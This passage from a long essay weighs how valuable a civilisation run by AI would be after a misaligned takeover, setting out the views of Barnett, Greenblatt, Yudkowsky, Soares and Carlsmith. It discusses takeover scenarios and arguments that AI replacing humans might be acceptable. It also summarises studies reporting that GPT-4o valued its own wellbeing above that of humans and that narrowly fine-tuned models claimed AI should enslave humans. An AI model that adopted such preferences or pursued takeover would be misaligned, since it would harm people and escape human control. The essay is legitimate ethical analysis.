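He also describes how competition could produce such a future without any takeover. In an economy of emulations, businesses might not need whole minds. They could buy separate modules for mathematics or planning, connect them in whatever way worked best and drop everything that didn't earn money. If only whole minds are conscious, consciousness could disappear while the economy kept growing. A misaligned AI could reach the same result more directly by building only machines that feel nothing. It might have no reason to prevent or create consciousness, so the outcome could depend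 on whether difficult work requires it.

Many philosophers think a civilisation without conscious beings would be worthless. *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* defends the phenomenal theory of welfare, on which only conscious beings can be well or badly off. On this theory, a civilisation of unconscious beings would contain no welfare, however intelligent they were.

Some possible futures fall in between. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin wrote up, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes minds that have experiences but never feel good or bad. If welfare depends only on how good or bad experiences feel, nothing would ever go well for anyone in a civilisation of such minds.

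Perhaps a being can matter even if its life can't go well or badly. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, notes that we owe people respect as well as kindness. For example, it may be wrong to read a friend's diary even if the friend never finds out and is no worse off. An AI that made its own choices but felt nothing might have a similar claim to respect, and it could then be wrong to take over its affairs. This would change how people ought to treat an unconscious civilisation, but it wouldn't be a reason to want one, because a duty to respect existing beings doesn't imply that the universe is better with more of them.

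### A civilisation full of suffering

An AI-run future could also be much worse than an empty one. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue that an AI could cause vast suffering without being cruel. Pain occurs in a wide range of animals, perhaps because it is the simplest way to guide behaviour. An AI that needed huge numbers of robots or software agents might give them something like pain for the same reason. An AI with no equals might also not need the empathy that humans evolved to feel for each other.

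Sotala and Gloor also consider "suffering subroutines", parts of an AI's own software that can suffer. These would be more common if very simple programs can suffer than if suffering requires something complicated, such as a particular kind of self-model. Bostrom raises a related danger in *Superintelligence*. To predict people accurately, an AI might run simulations so detailed that the simulated people were conscious, then delete them once it had its answer.

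A takeover by an indifferent AI could lead to this future, but nobody can say how likely that is. Evolution had to work with the animals it already had, but a superintelligent engineer could start from scratch and might find a way to control its workers without hurting them. Alignment doesn't rule out the danger because, as Sotala and Gloor point out, developers could build an AI to care only about humans, and it might ignore suffering in every other kind of mind.

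People who care most about preventing suffering may rank these futures in an unusual order. One commenter on Christiano's essay said they would be happy with an unaligned AI as long as it didn't create much more suffering. On that view, the Disneyland with no children is a fairly good result, and could be better than a conscious civilisation in which most lives are happy but some are terrible.

### Consciousness, welfare, aims and consent

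Whether a future without biological humans is good depends mainly on whether anyone in it is conscious, whether their lives go well, what goals they pursue, and whether humans agreed to be replaced.

| Future | Is anyone conscious? | Do lives go well? | Are the aims good? | Did humans agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen emulation | Uncertain | Depends on how emulations have to live | About as good as ours, at first | Yes |
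| Enhanced descendants | Very probably | Unknown | Could drift a long way | Yes, one generation at a time |
| Deliberate handover to AI | Uncertain | Unknown | Depends on how well people judged the AI | Yes, though AI might have manipulated them |
| Conscious AI with foreign aims | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No, if it began with a takeover |
| Unconscious civilisation | No | Nobody has a life that goes well, on the phenomenal theory | Unknown | Perhaps, by mistake |
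| Vast suffering | Yes | No | Cruel or indifferent | Almost certainly not |

A future can have some of these features and lack others. Suppose a million conscious AI systems use every galaxy they can reach for a pointless project. Their lives go well, but they waste nearly everything by pursuing that aim. An AI that felt nothing could bring about a much better future if it aimed to create other beings with good lives, as Greaves allows.

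Unlike the rest, consent concerns how a future began. Two identical AI civilisations could flourish for a billion years, one after people freely chose to have no more children and the other after an AI killed everyone. A total utilitarian would value the two futures almost equally, but on a person-affecting view the killing could matter more than everything that came after it.

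## The critics' argument that an AI civilisation could be as valuable as ours

Some arguments for making AI risk the world's top priority assume that nothing valuable could happen after humans died out. That would be roughly true if an asteroid killed everyone, but a misaligned AI that did so would still exist afterwards, and it might build a civilisation as large as any humans could have built. Matthew Barnett has argued, mainly in two posts from December 2023 and April 2024, that such a civilisation could be about as valuable as ours.

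### An asteroid and a takeover

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if a civilisation from Earth spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

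10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Each century of delay therefore means losing about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Even if people could live only in biological bodies, with ten billion of them around each star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding into space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically speed up or slow down their expansion only by years or decades, so starting late would lose very little compared with never starting. He calculated that, for a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

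In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" refers to the loss from expanding late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly. One of the page's examples, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is a sudden asteroid impact that makes humanity extinct.

Barnett thinks people have carried this argument over from asteroids to AI without checking that it still works. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that unaligned AI systems would probably spread through space themselves, so the alternative to a human civilisation would be an AI civilisation, not an empty universe. He accuses those who apply Bostrom's argument to AI of confusing existential risk with the risk that another form of life will replace humans.

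Bostrom's own estimates partly support Barnett. The larger estimate is about a thousand trillion times the smaller one because it counts minds that run on computers. Anyone who relies on it accepts that a mind can matter without a biological body. But they accept this only for simulated humans, whose lives Bostrom assumes would be worth living, and an AI's mind could be very different.

The contrast with an asteroid isn't always sharp, either. One commenter thought intelligent life would probably evolve again within 300 million years of an extinction, so even an asteroid might not leave the universe empty for good. An AI could also cause a disaster without being able to replace us. For example, a fairly weak system that killed everyone by mishandling nuclear weapons might stop working soon afterwards.

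### What a takeover would cost

Let a human-run future be worth 1 and an AI-run future be worth r. If the probability of takeover is p, the expected value of the future is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × r = 1 − p(1 − r)

The possibility of takeover therefore costs p(1 − r). The next table uses invented numbers and assumes a 10 percent chance of takeover.

| Value of an AI-run future (r) | Expected loss from the risk of takeover |
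|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 1.2 | −2%, which is a gain |

In the first row, the takeover is as bad as an asteroid strike that leaves nothing. Christiano, forced to guess, said that AI flourishing makes up for about a quarter of the loss, which gives an r of 0.25 and a loss of 7.5 percent. If the AI filled the universe with suffering, r would be negative and the loss could exceed 10 percent.

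A high r isn't enough to defeat Bostrom's argument. If r is 0.9, preventing one percentage point of takeover risk is still worth about a million years of delay, a tenth of what he calculated. A total utilitarian would have to think that r was extremely close to 1, or above it, to consider the long-run loss from takeover unimportant. Barnett thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that r is well below 1, but he doesn't claim to know that it is that high.

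r also depends on what humans would do with the universe. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and an AI-run future is worth 20. If humans would create a future worth 80, r is 0.25. If they would waste most of their opportunities and create one worth 25, r is 0.8, even though the AI civilisation is the same. Much of Barnett's case consists of reasons to expect less from humans.

### Whether the AI systems would be conscious

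Total utilitarianism doesn't favour human aims over others. Alignment changes what AI systems want, but Barnett expects them to get what they want either way, so he doesn't find it obvious that alignment would increase total wellbeing. He considers two reasons why it might. One is that aligned AI systems may be more likely to be conscious than unaligned systems.

He doubts this partly because consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. If such different animals became conscious separately, sophisticated minds may tend to develop consciousness.

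Barnett also argues that leading theories of consciousness don't require biology. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a mind makes it available to many of its parts at once. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's multiple drafts model traces consciousness to many processes that interpret the world in parallel. A computer could in principle do either of these things.

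Finally, he argues that aligned and unaligned systems would learn from much the same human data and that developers would build them in similar ways, so whatever made one kind conscious would probably make the other conscious too.

The evidence from octopuses is weaker than it looks, because evolution produced both octopuses and humans. One commenter on the post, who works on AI alignment, pointed out that an animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and suggested that pleasure and pain may help it do both. In current AI systems, a separate training process adjusts the network. The network never receives its own score as an input, so it may have no use for anything like pain. The commenter put the chance that something like this is right at about 20 percent, but admitted the number was made up.

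The two theories Barnett chose don't settle the question either, because both define consciousness by how a mind processes information. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a brain is made of will reject them.

Barnett's comparison between aligned and unaligned systems is stronger, because it could be right even if no AI is ever conscious. It makes the consciousness of AI workers a poor reason to prefer an aligned future. But people in charge of an aligned future could investigate which systems are conscious and decide to create more of them. An AI that took over might never investigate, so the two futures could contain different numbers of conscious minds even if they began with the same technology.

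Suppose someone is certain that humans are conscious and 70 percent sure that unaligned AI systems would be. If conscious AI systems would create as much value as humans, r averages 0.7. Conscious AI systems would have to create about 1.4 times as much value as humans to bring the average up to 1. Barnett thinks they might, because a more sophisticated or efficiently designed mind could hold more value for the same amount of matter and energy.

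Conscious minds can also pursue strange aims. Barnett imagines paperclip makers who feel real satisfaction at each new paperclip. He sees no moral difference between their satisfaction and a person's pleasure in owning a luxury watch. In both cases the object matters little, but the satisfaction is real. So an AI's arbitrary goals don't by themselves show that its civilisation would be worthless.

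They don't show that its members would be happy, either. One sympathetic reader of the post expected AI systems to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. The reader also worried, much as Sotala and Gloor do, that fear and stress might make the systems better workers.

Preference utilitarians think the best outcome is the one that satisfies preferences most fully. Barnett suggests that on this view, an AI's preferences could matter even if the AI were not conscious. A commenter doubted that many preference utilitarians would agree, arguing that nobody wants to satisfy an electron's "preference" for being near protons.

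People who worry about AI risk don't usually seem to dismiss digital minds. A commenter on Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written* shared results from a survey that asked people in the effective altruism movement whether most of the future's expected value comes from the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds. Overall, about 22 percent agreed and 47 percent disagreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed. The question didn't distinguish between minds that humans choose to create and minds that take over, so people who agreed could still think a takeover would destroy most of the future's value.

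### Whether aligned AI would create more good lives

The other reason to expect alignment to increase wellbeing is that some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings. If AI systems share human aims, at least some of them will share this one. Barnett finds this argument more plausible than the one about consciousness, but still weak.

He argues that few people are total utilitarians and that, apart from wanting children, most show little interest in creating new conscious beings for their own sake. People breed other animals mainly to use them, especially for meat. Many people also hold views that total utilitarians would reject. For instance, they want to preserve wild habitats, where an AI that cared less about nature might build a data centre that could one day support an enormous number of happy digital minds.

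In a 2023 post on alignment and moral achievement, Barnett uses household budgets to predict what people would do with aligned AI. In 2019 the median American household spent about 3.1 percent of its money on voluntary gifts and charity. Most of the rest went on the household's own needs, such as housing and transport. Aligned AI would make people much richer, but Barnett expects them to keep spending mostly on themselves, their families and their friends. People today are already many times richer than their ancestors, and he doesn't think wealth has made them selfless.

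Barnett doesn't expect companies to sell AI systems that work for the good of all sentient beings, because customers want systems that serve their own interests. If AI systems that can suffer turn out to be more productive, people might accept the suffering as they accept factory farming. Whether most AI workers are conscious would then depend on whether conscious workers are cheaper, and he expects the costs to be similar whoever is in charge.

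In the comments on the 2023 post, Wei Dai questioned whether we can infer much about the distant future from today's budgets. He thought people's selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was vastly richer. Moral goals can use any amount of resources, so most of what was left might then go to them. Barnett replied that this hasn't clearly happened so far, since people don't obviously give away a larger share of their income than their ancestors did.

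Dai's question is a serious problem for the comparison, because how people spend $60,000 a year is weak evidence of what they would do with a galaxy. A household with a mortgage has to choose between charity and things it needs, but one that owned a galaxy would already have everything it could use. The 3 percent might not even be a bad sign, because Greenblatt's main reply to Barnett is that resources people spend deliberately on creating value could produce far more of it than everything else combined.

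Barnett also thinks that an unaligned AI's aims would be less alien than most people expect. AI systems learn mainly from human writing, so they pick up human ideas about what is valuable, and he expects these ideas to influence their preferences. He admits that an AI could understand human values without adopting them, but he sees little reason to expect one to want anything as perverse as making as many paperclips as possible. He has guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was already more utilitarian than the average human.

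The text a language model produces about morality doesn't show what a much more powerful system would do if it controlled everything. Human writing also contains many moral views, including cruel ones. Training on this writing makes a future filled only with paperclips less likely, but it doesn't make total utilitarianism likely.

The number of minds could matter as much as their aims. Barnett has suggested that humans with aligned AI may choose to remain a small, very rich population, while unaligned AI systems may multiply into a huge population with less wealth each. A total utilitarian could prefer the second future, because many moderately happy beings can have more total wellbeing than a few very happy ones.

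### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that people should deliberately bring about their own extinction if they can create artificial beings with better lives. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people can provide a much better world for future generations at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
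2. Before very long, people may be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits they choose.
3. Replacing humans with well-designed beings of this kind could be a way to provide a much better world.
4. So people should engineer their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to their replacements.

Shiller's argument does not support a misaligned takeover. His first premise requires the sacrifice to be small, which rules out killing billions of people. His second requires people to choose what their successors will be like, and a misaligned takeover happens because people failed to do this. The good future he describes, in which humans are extinct, depends on people keeping control of the technology until the end.

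It is also unclear whether humans would need to go extinct. In the argument, humans and their replacements compete for the resources of one planet. If artificial beings could spread to other stars, humans could keep the Earth, much as in the deal that Forethought considers, and replacing them would add almost nothing to the total value.

### Who has the burden of proof

Barnett thinks people who expect an AI-run future to be much worse should have to show that it would be. He accepts some weak reasons to expect humans to do better, but doesn't think anyone should base enormous decisions on them. In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he put the chance that alignment work does harm, by total utilitarian standards, at more than 30 percent and perhaps more than 40.

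That much uncertainty doesn't make alignment neutral on average. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that r is 1.2 and a 60 percent chance that it is 0.3. The average is

0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.66

A 10 percent chance of takeover would then reduce the future's expected value by 3.4 percent, even though takeover has a 40 percent chance of making the future better. Alignment would be neutral on average only if the futures in which AI does better than humans were good enough or likely enough to make up for the ones in which it does worse.

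The commenter who works on alignment thought that ignorance about AI's aims was itself a reason to prefer humans, and used a toy model to explain why. Imagine a million possible sets of values. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including total utilitarianism, and an aligned AI gives each of these equal weight, so total utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the weight. An unaligned AI holds some number S of values, picked at random from the million. The chance that total utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, its weight is 1/S. Its expected weight is therefore

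S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

In this model, total utilitarians do a thousand times better with humans than with an AI, even if they know nothing about what the AI wants. This is because they know that some humans agree with them, and values picked again at random would probably not include theirs.

Barnett objected that the argument treats total utilitarianism as a fragile human accident. He thinks "create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious beings might discover. He compared it to pyramids, which many civilisations might think of building because they are simple structures. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and thought some humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which an AI might lack.

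Barnett also asked why the same reasoning doesn't make people afraid of their grandchildren, whose values are also unknown. Utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago, so human values can change a lot. The commenter agreed that such change was worrying, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AI.

The commenter is right that not knowing an AI's values is no reason to expect as good a future from it as from humans. But the factor of a thousand comes from assuming that an AI's values are random, which is unrealistic for a system that learns from human writing. The real difference could be much smaller, and we can't use the model to estimate how small.

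The commenter and Barnett also had different kinds of AI in mind. Barnett used "unaligned" to describe the kind that companies would build if alignment researchers stopped work tomorrow, which developers would still train to be helpful and polite. He compared it to an employee who doesn't share all of the employer's aims but behaves well and fits into society. The commenter thought this sounded more like a world in which alignment had gone fairly well.

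This difference matters a great deal for estimating r, the value of the future after a takeover. Barnett has written elsewhere that he expects unaligned AI systems to seek legal rights, find jobs and trade with people, and thinks it less likely that any of them will seize power by force. But an AI that has seized power against everyone's wishes, and perhaps killed billions of people, is probably not typical of the systems he describes. His reasons for trusting ordinary unaligned AI may therefore lead to too high an estimate of r.

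### The people who would die

Barnett's argument doesn't make the deaths of people alive today any less bad. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he calls the death of every human "a devastating tragedy" and says he doesn't want an AI to replace him or anyone else by force. He claims only that losing eight billion people would be less bad than losing all the value the universe could ever contain.

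He wrote this partly in reply to a commenter who thought his posts sometimes seemed to imply that human extinction might be fine if it led to more wellbeing. The commenter compared that idea to excusing genocide because the people who replaced the victims were happier or more numerous. The commenter argued that classical utilitarianism may well imply the idea, and that this was a reason to reject pure classical utilitarianism.

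Barnett isn't a strict total utilitarian. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he compares three moral views. For total utilitarians, he thinks the value of alignment is unclear. Alignment is clearly valuable for people who care most about preserving the human species, though he rejects this view as speciesist. It is also clearly valuable for people who care most about those alive now or in the near future, because aligned AI systems would have strong reasons to keep them alive. He finds total utilitarianism and this last view the most convincing, and he supports useful alignment work mainly because it would benefit people who already exist.

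Bostrom's 2003 paper reached a similar result for people with person-affecting views. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from expansion into space, he wrote, each person would lose about 40 years of life on average in a sudden extinction. He counted this as a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

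## The reply that value is lost unless someone aims at it

People who expect an AI-run future to be nearly worthless mainly answer critics like Barnett by arguing that few possible futures are good, and that an AI won't bring one about unless something makes it aim for one. They can argue this without thinking that humans are special. If they are right, an AI with other goals would lose most of the value even if it were conscious and not cruel.

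### A mind that never gets bored

In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come from human morals, reliably and in detail. He would still be happy with a galactic civilisation of beings who look nothing like us and enjoy things we could never understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go right.

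He argues that human value has many parts, and that losing just one can be enough to ruin everything. Suppose an AI shares almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Nobody suffers, and no moment could be improved by the AI's standards, but most people would still feel that nearly everything had been lost.

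Yudkowsky gives two more examples. An AI might want the feelings people enjoy without caring what the feelings are about, so its minds would feel that they had made a discovery or helped a friend when they had done neither. Or it might value discovery and friendship but not experience, and fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries and enjoy none of them. He thinks several omissions would be this bad, but not all of them.

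*In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of such values. It adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just the few things on the list. The range of values that would make a future good may therefore be wider than the word "fragile" suggests, since a successor could lack most human tastes and still fall within it.

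Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. A mind has to try new things to learn, but he says it needs to explore only a limited amount. Someone who moves to a new town might try twenty restaurants and then eat at the best one every night. An efficient AI would stop exploring once it no longer expected to find something better. People go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution.

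One critic thought competition would prevent this. Parrots and dogs get bored, while spiders and sea urchins don't seem to. The animals that get bored tend to live long in changing surroundings, where they have to keep learning. The critic argued that if many AI systems had to compete in a changing world, only curious ones would stay powerful. Yudkowsky's example would then apply only to a single AI with no rivals.

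Competition might well keep AI systems exploring, but they could explore the way a company does market research, without enjoying it or wanting anyone else to have a varied life. The evidence from animals is also limited, as the critic partly admitted, because all intelligent animals on Earth are related.

### Why welcoming strange minds is a human value

Many people who hear this argument suspect that it comes from prejudice against artificial minds. Soares wrote *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) to answer them. He says he would count it as a win if strange artificial minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand, but he doesn't expect this to happen by default.

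In one of his parables, humans travelling between the stars meet the drones of an ant queen. The drones politely explain that they would like to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they propose to trade. When the humans learn that the queen is sentient, they are puzzled, because they expect all sentient beings to respect each other. The drones reply that no, "that's a you thing".

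The ant queen's experiences may matter as much as anyone's, but that doesn't make her care about the experiences of others. This is why Christiano separates whether an AI is a moral patient from whether satisfying its preferences would be good. Soares argues that the wish to include everyone is itself a preference, which an AI may lack. He wants an AI to share his wish that everyone, including aliens, should have ice cream they enjoy, even if it doesn't share his taste for vanilla.

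Another parable illustrates how an AI could have complex aims and still create nothing of value. It responds to the hope that an AI trained on so much data would have richer aims than making paperclips. The AI in the parable has many complicated drives. It burns every living thing for fuel and builds galaxies full of puppet shows in which vaguely human figures dance and speak. No two of their utterances are alike, but nobody is watching, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart.

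Soares says he is stating his position rather than arguing for it. The parables show that someone can love alien minds and still fear an AI takeover, so it is unfair to dismiss that fear as prejudice. But they don't establish how likely the puppet shows are.

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book. There they answer people who ask why humanity shouldn't let something smarter replace it. They write that they care about minds of every kind and think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they argue that killing everyone alive would be a tragedy in itself, that the AI might not be conscious, and that a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds.

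Yudkowsky and Soares describe the problem as a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". They argue that most possible minds don't value diversity. If one of these minds gets absolute power first, it can use its head start to stop any other civilisation from developing in its part of the universe, so people who want a diverse future shouldn't give it that power. Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to such minds existing, and they think a few might make the universe more interesting in the distant future, with suitable safeguards.

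They also do not want to preserve today's values for ever, which they compare to freezing morality as it was thousands of years ago. They want people to stop racing to build superintelligence and take time to learn which kinds of mind would be good to create.

*Losing the Future*, also part of the supplement, gives a general reason for expecting an empty universe. A feature of minds or lives will probably last into the distant future only if something wants it there. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't need pleasure or pain, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence won't need consciousness either. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its own consciousness if that helped it reach its goals.

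Yudkowsky and Soares guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a smaller chance that it would care about happy experiences. That is much less confident than Yudkowsky's claim in 2009. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI values happiness and covers the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel maximum pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this a terrible loss compared with the varied lives that could have existed. A total utilitarian who thinks pleasure is all that matters might call it the best future possible. If the other 80 percent of outcomes were worth nothing, that person would expect an AI-run future to be worth a fifth of the best one. So the size of the target depends on the theory of value as well as on the AI.

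### Deliberate value and by-products

Barnett argued that if most conscious minds exist because their work is useful, a future run by AI could contain about as much wellbeing as one run by people. Greenblatt replied in a long exchange of comments that nearly all the value in either future would come from agents deliberately trying to create it. A mind designed to run a factory might happen to enjoy its life, but the same amount of computing could produce vastly more value if it were used for a mind designed to have the best life possible.

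An invented example shows how much this could matter. Imagine that a civilisation has 100 units of resources. It spends 99 of them on ordinary production, and each unit yields 1 unit of value by accident. It spends the last one on creating good lives, and because somebody has aimed it at value, it is 1,000 times as effective. The total is

99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,099

One percent of the resources produces 91 percent of the value. The next table compares this human-run future with several AI-run futures that have the same resources. In two of them, the AI aims at something close to what people value, and each unit of resources it spends on that aim yields 10 units of value rather than 1,000.

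| What the AI does | Total value | Compared with the human-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing on creating value | 100 | 9% |
| Spends 0.5% on it | 599.5 | 55% |
| Spends 2% on it | 2,098 | 191% |
| Spends 1% on a close variant | 109 | 10% |
| Spends everything on a close variant | 1,000 | 91% |

If Greenblatt is right, what matters is how much of its resources each civilisation aims at value and how well it aims, and it hardly matters whether AI workers are conscious. Greenblatt guessed that two agents who both tried to create good experiences could easily disagree so much that one thought the other's results were 100 times worse. That is why the variant in the table yields 10 units.

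The last row gives Barnett's view some support. Even an AI that aims badly could do almost as well as people if it cared about nothing else, because people in this example devote so little to the task. An AI that devoted twice as much as people to exactly the right aim would do better than them. Barnett had already argued that AI systems might be more utilitarian than humans, and Greenblatt's argument doesn't rule this out.

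Barnett also objected to treating selfish spending as unimportant. If an AI gave itself an intensely happy experience, he said, the experience would be worth as much as if another agent had provided it out of kindness. Greenblatt agreed that the motive made no difference but thought the number of minds that benefited did. Selfish people would use the universe to benefit about ten billion humans, when it could support enormously more minds. Selfish AI systems might be more numerous than humans, but he thought current training methods would probably make AI systems care about causing particular outcomes rather than about their own experiences.

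Greenblatt gave two reasons to expect people to do better than AI systems at creating value. Some of the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they say is altruism, and he expected trade to help. If 10 percent of people, measured by wealth, want to create as much value as possible and the other 90 percent mainly want status, the second group may compete for things that need little computing power, such as land on Earth or the most beautiful stars. The first group could then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. Barnett's figures on household giving would then be less discouraging.

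These are plausible guesses about future people, and Greenblatt called his comments quick and messy. People who give money away today mostly try to help those who already exist, and they might not want to fill galaxies with new minds. Deliberate effort can also do harm. If 1 percent of resources went to someone who wanted others to suffer and was as effective as the altruists, that person could cancel out everything the altruists had achieved.

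Greenblatt said he wasn't giving his full case for human control. He expects thoughtful people to move towards views like his own as they reflect, and AI systems to have "somewhat messed up and complex and specific values", but he didn't defend either forecast in detail. He also argued that if Barnett's pessimism about people is right, and both humans and ordinary unaligned AI systems would waste the universe, then people should be very keen to hand most of it to a carefully designed successor whose moral views nearly everyone finds reasonable. Neither a takeover nor today's consumer habits would come close to producing that outcome.

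### Whether other people's values would fail too

Anyone who accepts that small differences in values are ruinous has to explain why the differences between human values are not. Carlsmith, who gave the value premise a 95 percent probability in 2021, presses this objection in *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

He first considers what he sees as the best argument that value is fragile, known as extremal Goodhart. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. Suppose one person likes tasty food and another likes sweet food. At a fruit stall they agree about nearly everything, because ripe fruit is both. But if a factory could make anything, the second person would order pure sugar. Similarly, two sets of values can favour the same options in every familiar case. But if a very powerful agent searches all possibilities for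 the one that scores highest on one set, the result may be no better by the other set's standards than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth roughly nothing.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, since it leaves unclear when or why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who noticed that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences are of a very particular kind, in which the AI lacks an entire value. An AI that wanted novelty a tenth less than people do might create a future nearly as good as the one people would create.

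But if the argument works, it applies to humans as well as to AI. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with one perfect experience repeated for ever, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. If they still thought so after careful reflection, a universe arranged to suit them would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who only want to prevent suffering, agree about most choices in daily life and often belong to the same small communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree slightly about which pleasure is best.

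Carlsmith follows this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that you could trust only your present self with the future, because a book or a documentary might change your values slightly by tomorrow. He stresses that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but he thinks the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's argument push in that direction unless something stops them.

Convergence could stop them. Humans have similar bodies and brains, so perhaps most of them would reach similar values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another possibility is that people's selfish wants are satisfied once they are rich enough, as Dai suggested to Barnett. Carlsmith then asks whether developers could make an AI whose wants can be satisfied too.

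The proponents therefore need to say more than that value is fragile. If tiny differences in values are ruinous, most futures run by humans are likely to go badly too, and an AI takeover destroys less value than it seems to. If tiny differences aren't ruinous, the proponents need to show that an AI's values would differ from ours by much more than one person's differ from another's. They may be able to show this. Carlsmith accepts that humans and AI systems start from very different places, and he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one filled with paperclips.

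The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on similar grounds. He thinks their argument would condemn any descendants who had changed a lot, including biological ones. One reply compared values to an engine. Random changes to an engine's design will nearly always break it, but an engineer can change it a great deal and improve it. Similarly, beings who love fun can take care to create others who love fun. This is a good but incomplete answer, and a reader then asked why people could make such careful changes to biological descendants and not to AI. Answering that requires evidence about how developers build AI, which the fragility of value doesn't provide.

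Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that any single agent gets unlimited power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions stop anyone from rearranging the world to suit themselves. It might help to treat AI as a problem about the balance of power as well as about values.

A balance of power wouldn't be enough by itself to make the future good. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may trade peacefully for a billion years and still produce only staples and thumbtacks. Carlsmith concludes that those who care about goodness need enough power to protect it, but don't need to rule. This fits well with Greenblatt's arithmetic, in which a small share of the universe can hold most of its value. In a misaligned takeover, people who care about value lose even that small share.

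### What models learn from human text

Researchers have begun to measure the values of language models, which helps somewhat in testing Barnett's expectation that training on human writing will make an AI's aims less alien.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then checked whether a single scale of value could account for a given model's choices. Such a scale fitted larger models better, which suggests that more capable systems have more consistent preferences. The models also had some preferences that few people would defend. The researchers calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

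Barnett and his opponents can both find support in this result. GPT-4o's preferences were about lives and wellbeing, which people also care about, rather than paperclips. But the relative weights were odd, and presumably nobody at OpenAI chose them. The researchers got the ten-to-one figure by fitting a curve to many forced choices between short descriptions, and a model's answers to such questions may not predict what it would do if it could act on them.

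In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues tested how easily a model's apparent values could change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user, then asked it about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions, not just about code.

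A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to about 50 percent in more capable models. Researchers at OpenAI had by then found activity inside affected models that corresponded to a sort of villainous character. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model's usual answers.

A small amount of training on a narrow task turned a polite model into an unpleasant one, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a model's good behavior. But the model came to act like a familiar kind of human villain, without acquiring the alien aims that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and the change was easy to reverse.

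None of this is strong evidence about a system able to take over the world. Such a system could think about its own values for a long time and resolve the conflicts between them, and nobody would be able to retrain it if it reached a strange conclusion. Soares is worried about what happens at that stage, so experiments on models that answer questions can neither confirm his worry nor rule it out.

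### A human dictator or an AI

Some people would use AI to seize power for themselves. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares such a person with an AI that seizes power for itself. He leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad, though he presents the work as a rough note.

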